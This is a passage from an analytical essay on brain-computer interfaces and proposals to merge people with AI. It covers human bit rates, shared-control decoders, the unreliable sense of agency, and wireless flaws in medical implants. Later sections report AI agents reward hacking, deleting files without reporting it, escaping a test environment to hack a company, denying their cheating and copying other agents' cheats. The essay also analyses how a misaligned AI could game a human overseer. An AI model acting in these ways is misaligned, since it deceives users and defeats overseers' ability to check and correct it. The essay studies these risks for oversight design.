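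Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he could just use a telephone. They call the belief that the mind works much faster than a person can speak or type "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and mistakes that range of choices for an ability to do them all at once.

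The results in Zheng and Meister's table vary more than their headline figure of 10 bits per second suggests, from about 5 for pressing the button that matches a light to between 30 and 50 for recognising an object. The figure for speech in 17 languages is 39. Some of the variation depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites the same 39 for speech analysed by its sounds, but about 13 for speech analysed by its words. Zheng and Meister say their rougher estimates are probably good to within a factor of two. "A few tens of bits per second at most" would be a safer reading than "10", but the higher figure barely helps the case for merger if keeping up with the AI requires thousands.

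Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). He has a point about the body, since describing the posture of 14 major joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each joint, takes about 465 bits per second. But overseeing an AI is a conscious task, so higher rates for unconscious processes would not help a person read its plans.

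That calculation comes from Matt Angle of Paradromics, who replied to the paper in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Although his company makes high-capacity implants, he largely accepts the estimate, at 10 to 50 bits per second, and says that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster. At that rate, he observes, an interface with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything they wanted to do over a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959. He defends high-capacity implants because people want to see and move for themselves. For example, telling a robot to take a shot would give a paralysed golfer little of the experience of playing golf.

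### The link or the brain

The person's useful output cannot exceed the lower of two rates: the rate at which the link can carry choices (L) and the rate at which the person can form and confirm them (P).

This explains why the same implant can transform one person's life and do little for another's. The man with ALS communicates very slowly without his interface, so L limits him and a better link helps him greatly. Someone who can talk and type already has a link roughly as fast as P, so raising L a hundredfold might save that person some effort and a little time.

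Musk expects more electrodes to raise the rate greatly. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that only about 10% to 15% of the first patient's electrodes were working, and he forecast 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and maybe a megabit in five years. The hardware could achieve a good part of this increase. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) reported more than 200 bits per second for the Connexus implant, against estimates of about 10 for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for those in a blood vessel. Paradromics' *Think Fast* advertised this as over 20 times faster than the performance Neuralink first reported. However, the benchmark was preclinical and measured how much information the electrodes could carry, which is L. It did not test whether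 a person could come up with things to say at that rate.

Even the cursor record mostly measures L. Researchers can count correct selections only if the test specifies which target to select, so the participant has nothing to decide.

More electrodes are still worth having, because neural signals are noisy and spread out, and a decoder may need a great deal of raw data to recover one simple choice reliably. Angle compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate only a few characters long. But more electrodes also damage more tissue. The workshop summary *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* says current electrodes damage too many cells, for each cell they record, to be scaled acceptably to a whole brain.

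According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), as recordings improve, the decoder starts to detect words the person is only considering, actions they are about to cancel and feelings they would rather not share. The person has not yet expressed any of these, and only they can pick out and approve the ones they mean. Better prediction reduces the number of selections at first, but a decoder that reads more of the brain also produces more candidates for approval. Jiang expects large early gains followed by strongly diminishing ones.

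Jiang also notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. This is the best argument Jiang offers advocates of merger. Jiang doubts that such a stream exists, partly because mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while the timing of brain rhythms stayed much the same, perhaps because the timing of muscles did too. This evidence is suggestive but far from proof, so the question remains open.

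To build an implant that speeds up thinking itself, instead of only the link, an engineer would have to know which part of the brain to change, and no one has found it. People seem to think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Zheng and Meister cannot say why. They point out that a network able to sort photographs into 1,000 categories used only as many units as there are neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex, so a shortage of neurons does not seem to be the reason, and the rate of ten bits per second is not a law of nature.

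### Reading what the AI produces

Musk complained about thumbs, which are a problem of output. Most of the work of overseeing an AI is input, because the person has to understand a long plan before giving a short answer. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for people working with AI agents, separates the two directions:

t = αI/ρ_in + (1 − α)I/ρ_out.

Here I is the total information exchanged, α is the share that goes from person to machine, ρ_in is the rate at which the person can send it, and ρ_out is the rate at which they can take in the rest. Suppose an exchange involves 1,000 bits, of which the person supplies a tenth. If they type at 10 bits per second and read at 40, they spend 10 seconds typing and 22.5 seconds reading, for a total of 32.5. An implant that made their output instantaneous would save less than a third of that time, because they would still need 22.5 seconds to read.

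In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that writing to the brain would solve this. The retina can already send nearly ten million bits a second to a visual cortex that specialises in interpreting them. Sending more data would do little for thinking or learning unless the brain also got better at interpreting it. As niplav notes, Bostrom was discussing interfaces as a route to superintelligence, not whether the result would be aligned, but his point applies equally to a person trying to follow an AI's work.

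*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a similar figure for the retina, scaled up to the human eye from recordings in guinea pigs, and puts reading at 28 to 45 bits per second. The rate therefore drops by a factor of more than 200,000 between the retina and the meaning of a sentence, and nearly all of that drop happens behind the eye. A cable that delivered text straight to the visual cortex would bypass the path from the eye, which is already fast.

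Ten AI agents that each produce 75 words a second would together produce 750. An adult reads non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or roughly 4 a second. At that speed, a person could read about 0.5% of the agents' output (4/750) as it was produced, and each second of it would take more than three minutes to read in full.

If an interface doubled the person's reading speed with no loss of understanding, they would see 8/750, or about 1.1%. That assumption is generous, since speed readers who triple their rate understand less. To see everything, the person would have to read 188 times faster than people do.

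As niplav objects, an interface gives only a constant speed-up, which a faster AI cancels. In the example, the share returns to 0.5% once the agents produce 1,500 words a second. A better interface only delays this. If the agents' output doubled every year, an interface that made people 100 times faster would keep the share above its starting point for less than seven years.

If the agents had to wait for the person to approve everything, they would work only as fast as the person could read, and niplav expects AI systems without a human part to outcompete them. Buterin's shorter feedback loop does not avoid this, because it reduces the delay before an answer arrives but not the time it takes to understand the question.

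### Deciding only what matters

The objection seems right that a person couldn't read everything the agents write. But most of it will be routine, and a hospital director doesn't read every patient's chart. An advocate of merger can reply that a person needs to decide only the few matters that count, and that 10 bits per second is plenty for those, since a yes or no takes one bit. Zheng and Meister likewise argue that a paralysed person can direct a robot with a command as short as "Siri: sip beer" if the robot predicts the user's most likely requests.

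Choosing the right decisions for a person to review can help more than speeding up the review. Suppose the agents make 10,000 decisions a day, of which 20 matter, and the person has time to study 100, at just under five minutes each. If the person picks 100 at random, they will miss all 20 important decisions on about four days in five. With an interface that doubles their speed, they could study 200 but would still miss all 20 on about two days in three. If a good selector picked out the 20 for them, they could study them all in under two hours without an implant.

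Selecting which decisions a person reviews does far more for human control than speeding up the person's answers, but the benefit depends on who does the selecting. No person can go through 10,000 decisions to find the 20 that need review, so an AI will probably do it. If that AI has the wrong goals, it can send 19 of them and leave out the one that the person would have stopped. The person would answer all 19 quickly and never know about the missing one, however high the interface's bit rate.

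Speed does help with checking the selector. If the person spends the whole day on random samples of the 10,000 decisions and always recognises a problem on seeing it, they have a 1% chance of finding any one decision that the AI has concealed, or 2% with the interface. An AI that regularly concealed decisions would have an even chance of being caught after 69 concealments, or 35 if the person had the interface. This benefit from a constant speed-up is real, and it might deter an AI that had to cheat often to reach its goal. An AI that needed to cheat only once would still have a 98% chance of escaping detection, even if the person had the interface.

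## Find out who decides when person and AI act together

If an AI chooses which decisions a person reviews, it already makes part of each decision. Something similar happens in the many BCIs that use shared control, where the output depends on both the person's neural signals and an AI's guess at their goal. Shared control can make an otherwise useless device useful to a paralysed person. But it also means that a maker's promise that "the person stays in charge" is too vague to assess until the maker says which of the AI's actions the person can stop, and how late they can stop them.

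### Commands, vetoes and closed loops

In the simplest arrangement, the AI carries out decoded commands. If a cursor drifts the wrong way, the user can see the mistake and steer back, which takes about a second. This safeguard weakens as each command covers more. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (Meunier, Žák and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the person supplies a high-level intention and a pre-trained AI agent settles the details. The team built a version that uses EEG to hold conversations, and hopes such systems will serve people whose cognitive impairments rule out an ordinary BCI. An AI that composes sentences greatly helps someone who can't, but that person may also struggle to notice when a sentence isn't what they meant.

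In another arrangement, the AI proposes actions and the person can veto them. Some systems do this with error-related potentials, brief changes in the EEG that occur when someone sees a thing go wrong. If the detector picks up this signal after a robot starts to move, the robot stops. *Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy* (2023) points out that users of such a system can give only "pass" and "stop" commands, and only passively. They can't ask for a route that the robot never tried. The system treats the absence of an error signal as approval, so a user who is dozing approves everything. Detectors also miss errors. One that catches 80% of a robot's wrong moves has only a 33% chance of catching five out of five.

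In a closed loop, the AI acts without the person's approval. A patient with an adaptive deep brain stimulator cannot veto a particular adjustment, and learns of it, if at all, by feeling the effect. The patient can only stop the whole treatment, and then the symptoms return. A clinician made the important decision earlier, by setting the range within which the stimulator may adjust itself. This arrangement works well for tremor, since nobody wants to approve each pulse. A person merged with a planning AI on the same terms would decide once, in advance, and afterwards could only accept everything it did or switch off something they had come to depend on.

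### What happens to an unexpected "stop"

The AI interprets even a plain command in light of its expectations before the command reaches anyone. Suppose a physiotherapist is bending a paralysed woman's arm and asks whether to go on. The woman, who speaks through a BCI, tries to say "stop". Her neural activity is noisy, but the pattern the decoder receives is four times as likely if she is attempting "stop" as if she is attempting "continue". But in the text the language model learned from, people at this point in a conversation say "continue" nine times out of ten.

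Bayes' rule gives the standard way of combining the two:

P(stop | signal) = P(signal | stop) × P(stop) / [P(signal | stop) × P(stop) + P(signal | continue) × P(continue)].

If the pattern occurs in 80% of attempts at "stop" and 20% of attempts at "continue", this comes to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

"Continue" gets the other 69%, so the device says "continue", and the physiotherapist keeps bending.

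The device's calculation is correct, and over many conversations it will be right more often than a device that ignores the language model. Suppose 10 out of 100 such answers are meant as "stop", and the neural evidence always favours one word or the other by 4 to 1. A decoder that uses only the neural signal gets 80 right, including 8 of the 10 refusals. The combined decoder gets 90 right by saying "continue" every time, so it never passes on a refusal. Its manufacturer could still advertise the higher accuracy.

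Real speech decoders have much better signals than this for most words, and the woman can try again. A second, independent attempt of the same strength would raise the probability of "stop" to 64%. But the example shows that shared control puts rarely sent messages at risk. If the language model had learned from the woman that she says "stop" half the time in physiotherapy, the probability would have reached 80% on her first attempt.

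The designers can also make the device cautious. If there is a 31% chance that the user meant "stop", the device should say "stop" whenever missing it would do more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a needless pause (0.69/0.31). Somebody has to decide how much worse a missed "stop" is, and it will seldom be the user. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* describes predictive algorithms as shaping the output in ways the user can't control. That seems right, and it makes the developer a third party to every sentence. Anyone who tampered with the decoder would be a party to it too.

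### The copilot study

In the best-known experiment on shared control, Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave EEG users an AI assistant that guessed what they were trying to do and helped them do it (*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, 2025). Three of the four participants had no motor impairment. The fourth, a man paralysed from the waist down, steered by attempting to move his legs.

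In the first task, participants moved a cursor to each of eight targets around a circle and held it there for half a second. The copilot was a small neural network that adjusted the cursor's path. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the unimpaired participants reached targets 2.1 times as often on average with the copilot as without it, and the paralysed man 3.9 times as often.

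In the second task, participants steered a robotic arm over a table to pick up a block and put it on a cross. A camera watched the table, and software found the blocks and crosses in its image. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or cross, it gripped or released by itself. The supplement to the study gives the number of attempts that succeeded:

| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
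|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First unimpaired participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed man did much better in a longer version with four blocks, where his success rate with the copilot was 93%, according to the review. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he took about six and a half minutes. A single-block attempt ended when he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of steering, but the longer version let him pick up a misplaced block and try again. Being able to undo an action may have mattered about as much to him as the copilot's guesses.

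These results come from a small, selected group. The researchers dropped two other volunteers with spinal injuries after a day because their attempted leg movements did not produce a clear enough EEG signal. Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the study had one patient, no control group and tasks unlike those of daily life.

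For every 10 targets the paralysed man reached alone, he would have reached 39 in the same time with the copilot. The copilot had to infer from his signals which of the eight targets he wanted, and without them it would have picked the right one about one time in eight. All 39 hits needed the man and 29 of them also needed the copilot, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit by percentage. It is more useful to separate choosing the goal from steering towards it. The man chose the goal and the software did much of the steering, which is why Fernández could say that the AI helps without taking control away from the user.

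That description is fair for eight targets on a screen, but harder to apply to the arm. The researchers had specified the two kinds of object its software looked for, "small cube" and "cross", so they had decided in advance which goals it could recognize. If a participant had wanted to carry a block across the table to a friend, the software would have put it down on the first free cross along the way.

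The researchers told participants which goal to pursue, so the experiment could not test a real disagreement between person and AI, although a few accidents came close. In four of the paralysed man's seven long runs, the arm acted only on the object that scored highest on a formula combining distance and direction of travel. Twice it failed to release a block over a cross he had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. These errors caused delays of 5 to 18 seconds. He could recover from all three, but might not have if the arm had been holding a cup of hot tea.

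### One sentence to Grok

Neuralink went much further at the end of October 2026, when it connected a trial participant's implant to an agent running on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company SpaceX. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) describes the demonstration. The participant, Kenneth, has had ALS for seven years. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and the agent takes over his computer to carry it out. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube. Neuralink's engineers built this and seven other features in 72 hours while living in his home. Another feature fed his decoded speech into a phone call, and he rang his wife for the first time in seven years.

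The article also explains the appeal of using an AI agent. Steering a cursor through a task can take a hundred small actions, and the user has to watch every one. With an agent, the user states their intent in one sentence and the AI does the rest, so each thought accomplishes more without extra electrodes.

The rest comes from what is on the screen and from the agent's training, as the bit rates from cursor and speech tests show. Suppose Kenneth makes a ten-word request at 75 words a minute, the speed Neuralink has reported for its speech decoder. The request takes eight seconds and conveys about 50 bits. If the agent then takes 100 steps, choosing each from eight equally likely options, its choices total 300 bits. At least 250 of those bits do not come from Kenneth. Most of the choices will be trivial, such as which button to press, but a few may matter if the task is to order medicine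 or to message one of two friends with the same name.

The agent may also start from the wrong sentence. Neuralink reported that 5.8% of words were wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, a ten-word request would come through without errors only 55% of the time. Many of the errors would be harmless, but an agent good at interpreting garbled requests will carry out a plausible wrong one without pausing.

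A month earlier, Neuralink had shown the same participant telling his partner "I love you". According to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026), he started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed it. Confirmation works well there because the phrase is the whole action, but confirming a request to an agent doesn't confirm the many steps that follow. To have similar control over those steps, the user needs the agent to pause before doing anything it cannot undo, and a way to halt it that doesn't depend on the same decoder correctly detecting the word "stop".

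### Feeling in control

Perhaps people would notice if the AI began to act for itself. Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's own actions the sense of agency, and several experiments have tested how reliable it is in BCI users.

The sense of agency does respond to some failures. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, first checked that participants could control a BCI reasonably well, then altered what they saw. When the feedback departed from the decoded activity, participants felt less responsible for the action. Assistance can also weaken the sense of agency. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* compared three degrees of automation in a kitchen where people used EEG, muscle signals and eye tracking to direct robots that fetched and carried for them. Users generally liked full automation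 because it was less work, but felt less in control. Full automation completed 66.7% of tasks, compared with 80% for shared control, according to PsyPost's *Brain controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload*.

Yet people also feel in control when they are not. *Mine Works Better*, a study of BCIs in virtual reality, summarises several experiments with sham feedback. In one, the software ignored what participants were trying to do and showed them success 80% of the time, and they still felt that they were causing the results. In another, participants operated a robotic avatar. When researchers added false successes that raised the apparent success rate from 80% to 90%, participants' ratings of their own agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. False successes helped people who had been doing badly, but made people who had been doing well worse at producing the right brain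 activity.

What users can observe explains these seemingly contradictory findings. They know what they wanted and see what happened, but they cannot see how the software got from one to the other. If the two match, the action feels like theirs. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* cites work in which assistance increased people's sense of agency over an unpredictable system by improving their results, even when they knew about the assistance. It also notes that the effect may disappear in people who already feel firmly in control. A BCI user with noisy signals is likely to mistake the AI's help for growing skill.

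Interviews suggest the same thing. *Consent in flux* draws on interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine BCI users, one of whom said the robotic arm became her arm on about the second day of training. When the device made mistakes, users tended to blame themselves. "When there was a wrong command, I got cross with myself," one said. Beginners may be less trusting. All seven people who tried a consumer EEG headset for *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* reported only partial or low control, and one wasn't sure whether the computer had sometimes acted instead.

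This evidence supports Musk's prediction that people would experience an AI's ideas as their own. The feeling of control would be least reliable as a warning when the AI is skilled enough to give people results that look like what they wanted, which is also when the stakes are highest. A better test is to compare the output with what the neural data alone would have produced, or to switch the assistance off at random and see what changes. Both tests require access to the device's records, which a user can't get through introspection.

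### The incentive to go around the person

niplav considers an AI that, unlike the AI discussed so far, guesses correctly but has different goals from the person's. If the person can interfere with its actions or change its goals, niplav argues, the AI will achieve less of what it aims for than it could, so it has an incentive to remove the person from the system.

One can put this as a sum. Let U be the value of a plan by the AI's own standards if it goes ahead, V the value of what happens if the person steps in, p the chance that they step in, and C what it costs the AI to get around them, including the risk of getting caught. The AI gains from bypassing the person when

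p × (U − V) > C.

Suppose U is 100, V is 0 and C is 10. If the person steps in 2% of the time, bypassing them is worth 2 to the AI, which is less than C, so the AI won't do it. If they step in half the time, bypassing them is worth 50, which is more than C. Better oversight therefore gives a misaligned AI more reason to escape it, unless the oversight also raises C. A faster interface would have this effect if it only let people object more often.

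With read access alone, the AI could lower p by asking questions when its records of the person's brain activity show that they are tired, or by wording a plan in the way they most often accept. With write access, it could lower C directly. niplav argues that humans have long experience of resisting manipulation through speech, because other humans have always attempted it, but that nothing has prepared the brain to resist an opponent that acts on its neurons. niplav also doubts that limiting the AI to a few bits and a few regions would make the connection safe, since the brain isn't divided into sealed compartments. These concerns are speculation about capable future systems, and today's stimulation is crude by comparison, but they add to the case for read-only access.

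An aligned AI, by contrast, shares the person's goals. If the person steps in for good reasons, V is higher than U and the AI gains by being stopped. But an advocate of merger can't rely on this argument, because it assumes the alignment that merger was supposed to produce.

A sceptic could better reply that the argument only works if the AI has goals of its own. niplav openly treats AI systems as maximisers (agents that always seek as much as possible of some quantity), because they find the mathematical descriptions of anything else unsatisfactory. Most existing BCI software isn't a maximiser in the relevant sense. A cursor decoder turns numbers into a direction and speed. The UCLA copilot learned by maximising a score, but it is a tiny network that nudges a cursor and can't represent the person as an obstacle, let alone plan around one.

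That reply is convincing for decoders, but much less so for the agents that companies now want to attach to them. These agents do pursue goals over many steps, though only the goals of their current task. Whether such an agent has lasting desires matters less than whether it will bypass a check that keeps it from finishing the task.

### How AI agents behaved in 2026

The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has tested 20 models for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task instead of doing it properly. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates from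 the same test of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The Grok figure stands out because Neuralink used Grok in its demonstration, though possibly not version 4.7. The figure doesn't mean that half of Kenneth's requests would go wrong, since a scenario written to detect cheating presumably offers a chance to cheat and opening YouTube does not. But among models released for the same kinds of work, the highest figure is nearly eighty times the lowest. A merger proposal that says only "an AI" therefore omits the choice of model, which is one of the main things that determine whether the merger is safe.

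Cheating here includes conduct that a user would be unlikely to spot. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it, so the user would have seen a completed task. The agent was taking a shortcut to fulfil the request, not pursuing a secret ambition. In a more serious case reported by InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

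Asking the agent afterwards is not a dependable remedy. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A person joined to such a model would be relying on it to report its own cheating.

If billions of people each had a personal AI, as Musk pictures, the AIs would also deal with one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if that cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat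 cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid's agents worked on shared tasks with automated checks, and nobody has run the experiment with human reviewers wearing BCIs. But a person's veto would have the same limitation as the AI reviewer's. It blocks one action by one agent, and the agents that saw the attempt may still copy it.

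## Check the implant's wireless links and programming equipment

A person's veto gives little protection if a stranger can also send instructions to the implant. Any implant that a clinician can adjust without surgery has to accept commands from outside the body, and several widely used models accepted them without checking who sent them. Most of the evidence comes from heart devices, which far more people have than brain implants. It is relevant because a pacemaker has the same main parts as a deep brain stimulator, and some companies make both.

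### Heart devices and insulin pumps

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and gives it a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) tested a model that Medtronic introduced in the United States in 2003. The device sent the patient's name, diagnosis and heart readings without encryption, and it obeyed commands without confirming that they came from an authorised programmer. It therefore met none of the three security goals. An eavesdropper could identify the patient, and an attacker who could also transmit could change the treatment, switch it off or order a shock. The researchers also found evidence that an attacker could keep the implant communicating indefinitely, which would drain its battery.

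Halperin and colleagues carried out their attacks on a laboratory bench, at distances of up to several centimetres, and did not test longer ranges. An unauthorised person could have done the same with an ordinary hospital programming device, because nothing in the ones the researchers tried restricted use to authorised staff. The researchers left out details that would help anyone repeat the attacks. They reported no fix from the manufacturer, but built prototypes of three defences.

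Eleven years later, a similar weakness was found in Conexus, the radio system that connects many Medtronic defibrillators to programmers and home monitors. According to *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)* (2019), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Conexus neither encrypted its messages nor checked who sent them. The flaw affected nearly 20 lines of implants because they all used Conexus. Someone within short range could read or rewrite an implant's memory, but only while its radio was on. In a clinic, staff have to start each radio session, and at home the radio comes on briefly to send scheduled reports and alerts.

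Medtronic added controls to detect misuse and wrote patches, which clinics install at routine visits. The third revision of the advisory lists patches for roughly half the affected product lines, three of them available only in the United States. Medtronic was still working on others.

Insulin pumps had comparable problems. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed at a conference that an attacker could manipulate his Medtronic pump by radio, according to *Medical device security*, a history on a personal blog. Marín Fàbregas, Singelée and colleagues (2016) later eavesdropped on the wireless link of a widely used pump. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled several older MiniMed models because someone nearby could connect to them and change their insulin delivery, and no software update could fix them. Patients could exchange these pumps for newer ones because they wear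 them outside the body, but surgeons would have to remove a brain implant with an unfixable flaw.

Equipment that patients keep at home can also have weaknesses. MyCareLink is a bedside monitor that collects data from a heart implant and sends them to the clinic. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (2025) reports that the monitor's stored files and log-in were poorly protected, so someone who physically tampered with it could read data or change how it worked. Medtronic began sending out automatic updates in June 2025, a month before CISA published the advisory. CISA (2026) revised that advisory and a 2018 advisory about the same monitor in May 2026.

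The most recent findings come from Marie Moe, a Norwegian security researcher who has a pacemaker. She had lived with it for four years when she began investigating the security of such devices in 2015, as she recounts in mnemonic's *Uncovering vulnerabilities in pacemakers*. By 2020, her project on equipment from the German manufacturer Biotronik had produced four master's theses. SINTEF's *Security testing of the pacemaker ecosystem* (2020) published the results of that stage after a year's embargo. Researchers use such embargoes to warn a manufacturer before the public.

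In 2026 Moe and two students, Shayan Alinejad and Kristian Karlsen, took control of a pacemaker itself. The device had once been implanted in Moe, and the students got it to run code of their choosing, according to Jørgenrud (2026) in *NTNU-studenter avslørte sikkerhetshull i pacemaker*. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker*, adds that the device did not check who was changing its settings or updating its software, and that the team demonstrated its attacks from close range. Laskov mentions neither a severity score nor a fix.

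Biotronik had replied to one of the earlier theses, on the programmer, saying that it distributed that device between 2001 and 2012, that the thesis tested software from 2011, and that later updates had dealt with the weaknesses and added individual passwords. This is a fair answer about the programmer, but a programmer password doesn't make a pacemaker check who is sending it instructions, which is the weakness that the 2026 study found.

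### Neurostimulators and their programmers

At least one brain stimulator has the same weakness. *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (Marin, Singelée and colleagues, 2018) examined a widely used model from a leading manufacturer and found that it exchanged messages with its programmer without encryption or any check on the sender. The team carried out several attacks that could endanger a patient's safety and privacy. These attacks are the closest thing in the public record to a demonstration of brainjacking.

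An attacker could alter the voltage, and The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018) listed loss of sensation, disability and death as possible consequences. These are predictions and aren't based on actual injuries to patients. The Register also reported that the researchers had one of the device's programming units to study, though they believed an attacker could succeed more slowly without one. They proposed a new design for the link, which requires small hardware changes, so it could protect future patients but not those who already have the old device.

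The devices that program implants also have weaknesses. CISA's *Medtronic N'Vision Clinician Programmer (Update A)* (2018) covers a handheld programmer for Medtronic's neurostimulators and drug pumps. It warns that someone who got hold of the programmer's removable memory card could read patients' data and, with enough skill, change the software that the programmer runs. Medtronic did not issue an update, but told hospitals to guard the cards, use only genuine ones and return them afterwards.

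Medtronic (2018) argued that the danger was small because the N'Vision has no network connection, stays in clinics and is never sold, only lent to physicians. The lack of a network connection is a strong protection, but the limits on physical access are weaker than they sound, because the security researcher who found the flaws had acquired an N'Vision, according to the same bulletin.

A later case turned out better. Medtronic found that two of the apps clinicians use to adjust nerve stimulators could revert to a default password after certain resets. CISA's *Medtronic Micro Clinician and InterStim Apps* explains that someone holding the programmer could then take over the therapy controls, which allow larger changes than the patient's own app, but could not exceed the limits already set for the therapy. Medtronic reported the flaw itself and released an update in February 2023. The limits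 are a useful precedent because they restrict the harm any unauthorised user can do, including one who exploits a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### What a severity score measures

CISA rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The basic score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit (E) with how much damage an exploit could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability (I). In version 3 of the system, if the damage stays within the part that has the flaw, the score is E + I, rounded up to one decimal place, where

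E = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × interaction

I = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a)].

The standard supplies a few fixed values for each term. Exploiting the software flaw in the N'Vision is difficult (0.44) and requires physical access (0.20). It requires no account on the device (0.85), but another person must act (0.62), such as a clinician who uses the altered card. These values give an E of 0.38. The possible damage to each of the three goals is high (0.56), so I is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The total is 6.25, which rounds up to 6.3.

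The Conexus flaw that lets an attacker rewrite an implant's memory scores 9.3. The attacker only has to be within short range (0.62), the exploit is simple (0.77), and nobody else has to take part (0.85), so E is 2.84. The damage can also spread beyond the flawed component, so CVSS uses a slightly different formula for I, which gives 5.76, and multiplies the sum of E and I by 1.08.

| Flaw | Access needed | Ease (E) | Damage (I) | Score |
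|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conexus radio system | Short range, while the radio is on | 2.8 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| MyCareLink home monitor | Physical | 0.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Clinician apps | Physical | 0.9 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| N'Vision programmer | Physical | 0.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

The damage figures are nearly the same in all four cases. Conexus scores three points higher than the N'Vision mainly because an attacker doesn't have to touch the equipment.

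Neither formula counts patients, attacks or injuries. A flaw with the same properties in an office printer would get the same score. The flaw in Conexus scored 9.3 because of what someone could do to a defibrillator under the right conditions, regardless of how often criminals had used the flaw.

The scores are also a poor guide to which of two similar flaws is worse. The clinician apps score slightly higher than the N'Vision, even though an intruder in the apps could not exceed the therapy limits and Medtronic fixed the flaw. A flaw's score also depends on the version of the scoring system. CISA gave the MyCareLink monitor 6.8 under version 3.1 and 7.0 under version 4, which moves the same flaw from "medium" to "high" on the standard's scale, while the advisory describes the findings as low-risk. Anyone comparing two implants would learn more from the access an attacker needs and the state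 of the fix than from the score.

### The search for an attack on a patient

There is no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate attack on a patient's implant through its wireless link or programmer. Halperin and colleagues knew of none in 2008. *Heart implants*, a report by Lager and Lichtsteiner (2025) for the German broadcaster DW, found still no known real-world hacks on implants in November 2025. CISA knew of no public exploits aimed at the N'Vision or the clinician apps, and had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws in the MyCareLink monitor. Moe's team took control of a pacemaker that was no longer implanted, and Radcliffe demonstrated the flaw in his pump on himself.

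One reason is probably that the attacks are a poor way to hurt someone. Most need an attacker who has technical skill and is either very close to the patient or holding the patient's equipment. Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis (2020) point out in *IMDfence* that anyone who gets that close has far easier ways to do harm.

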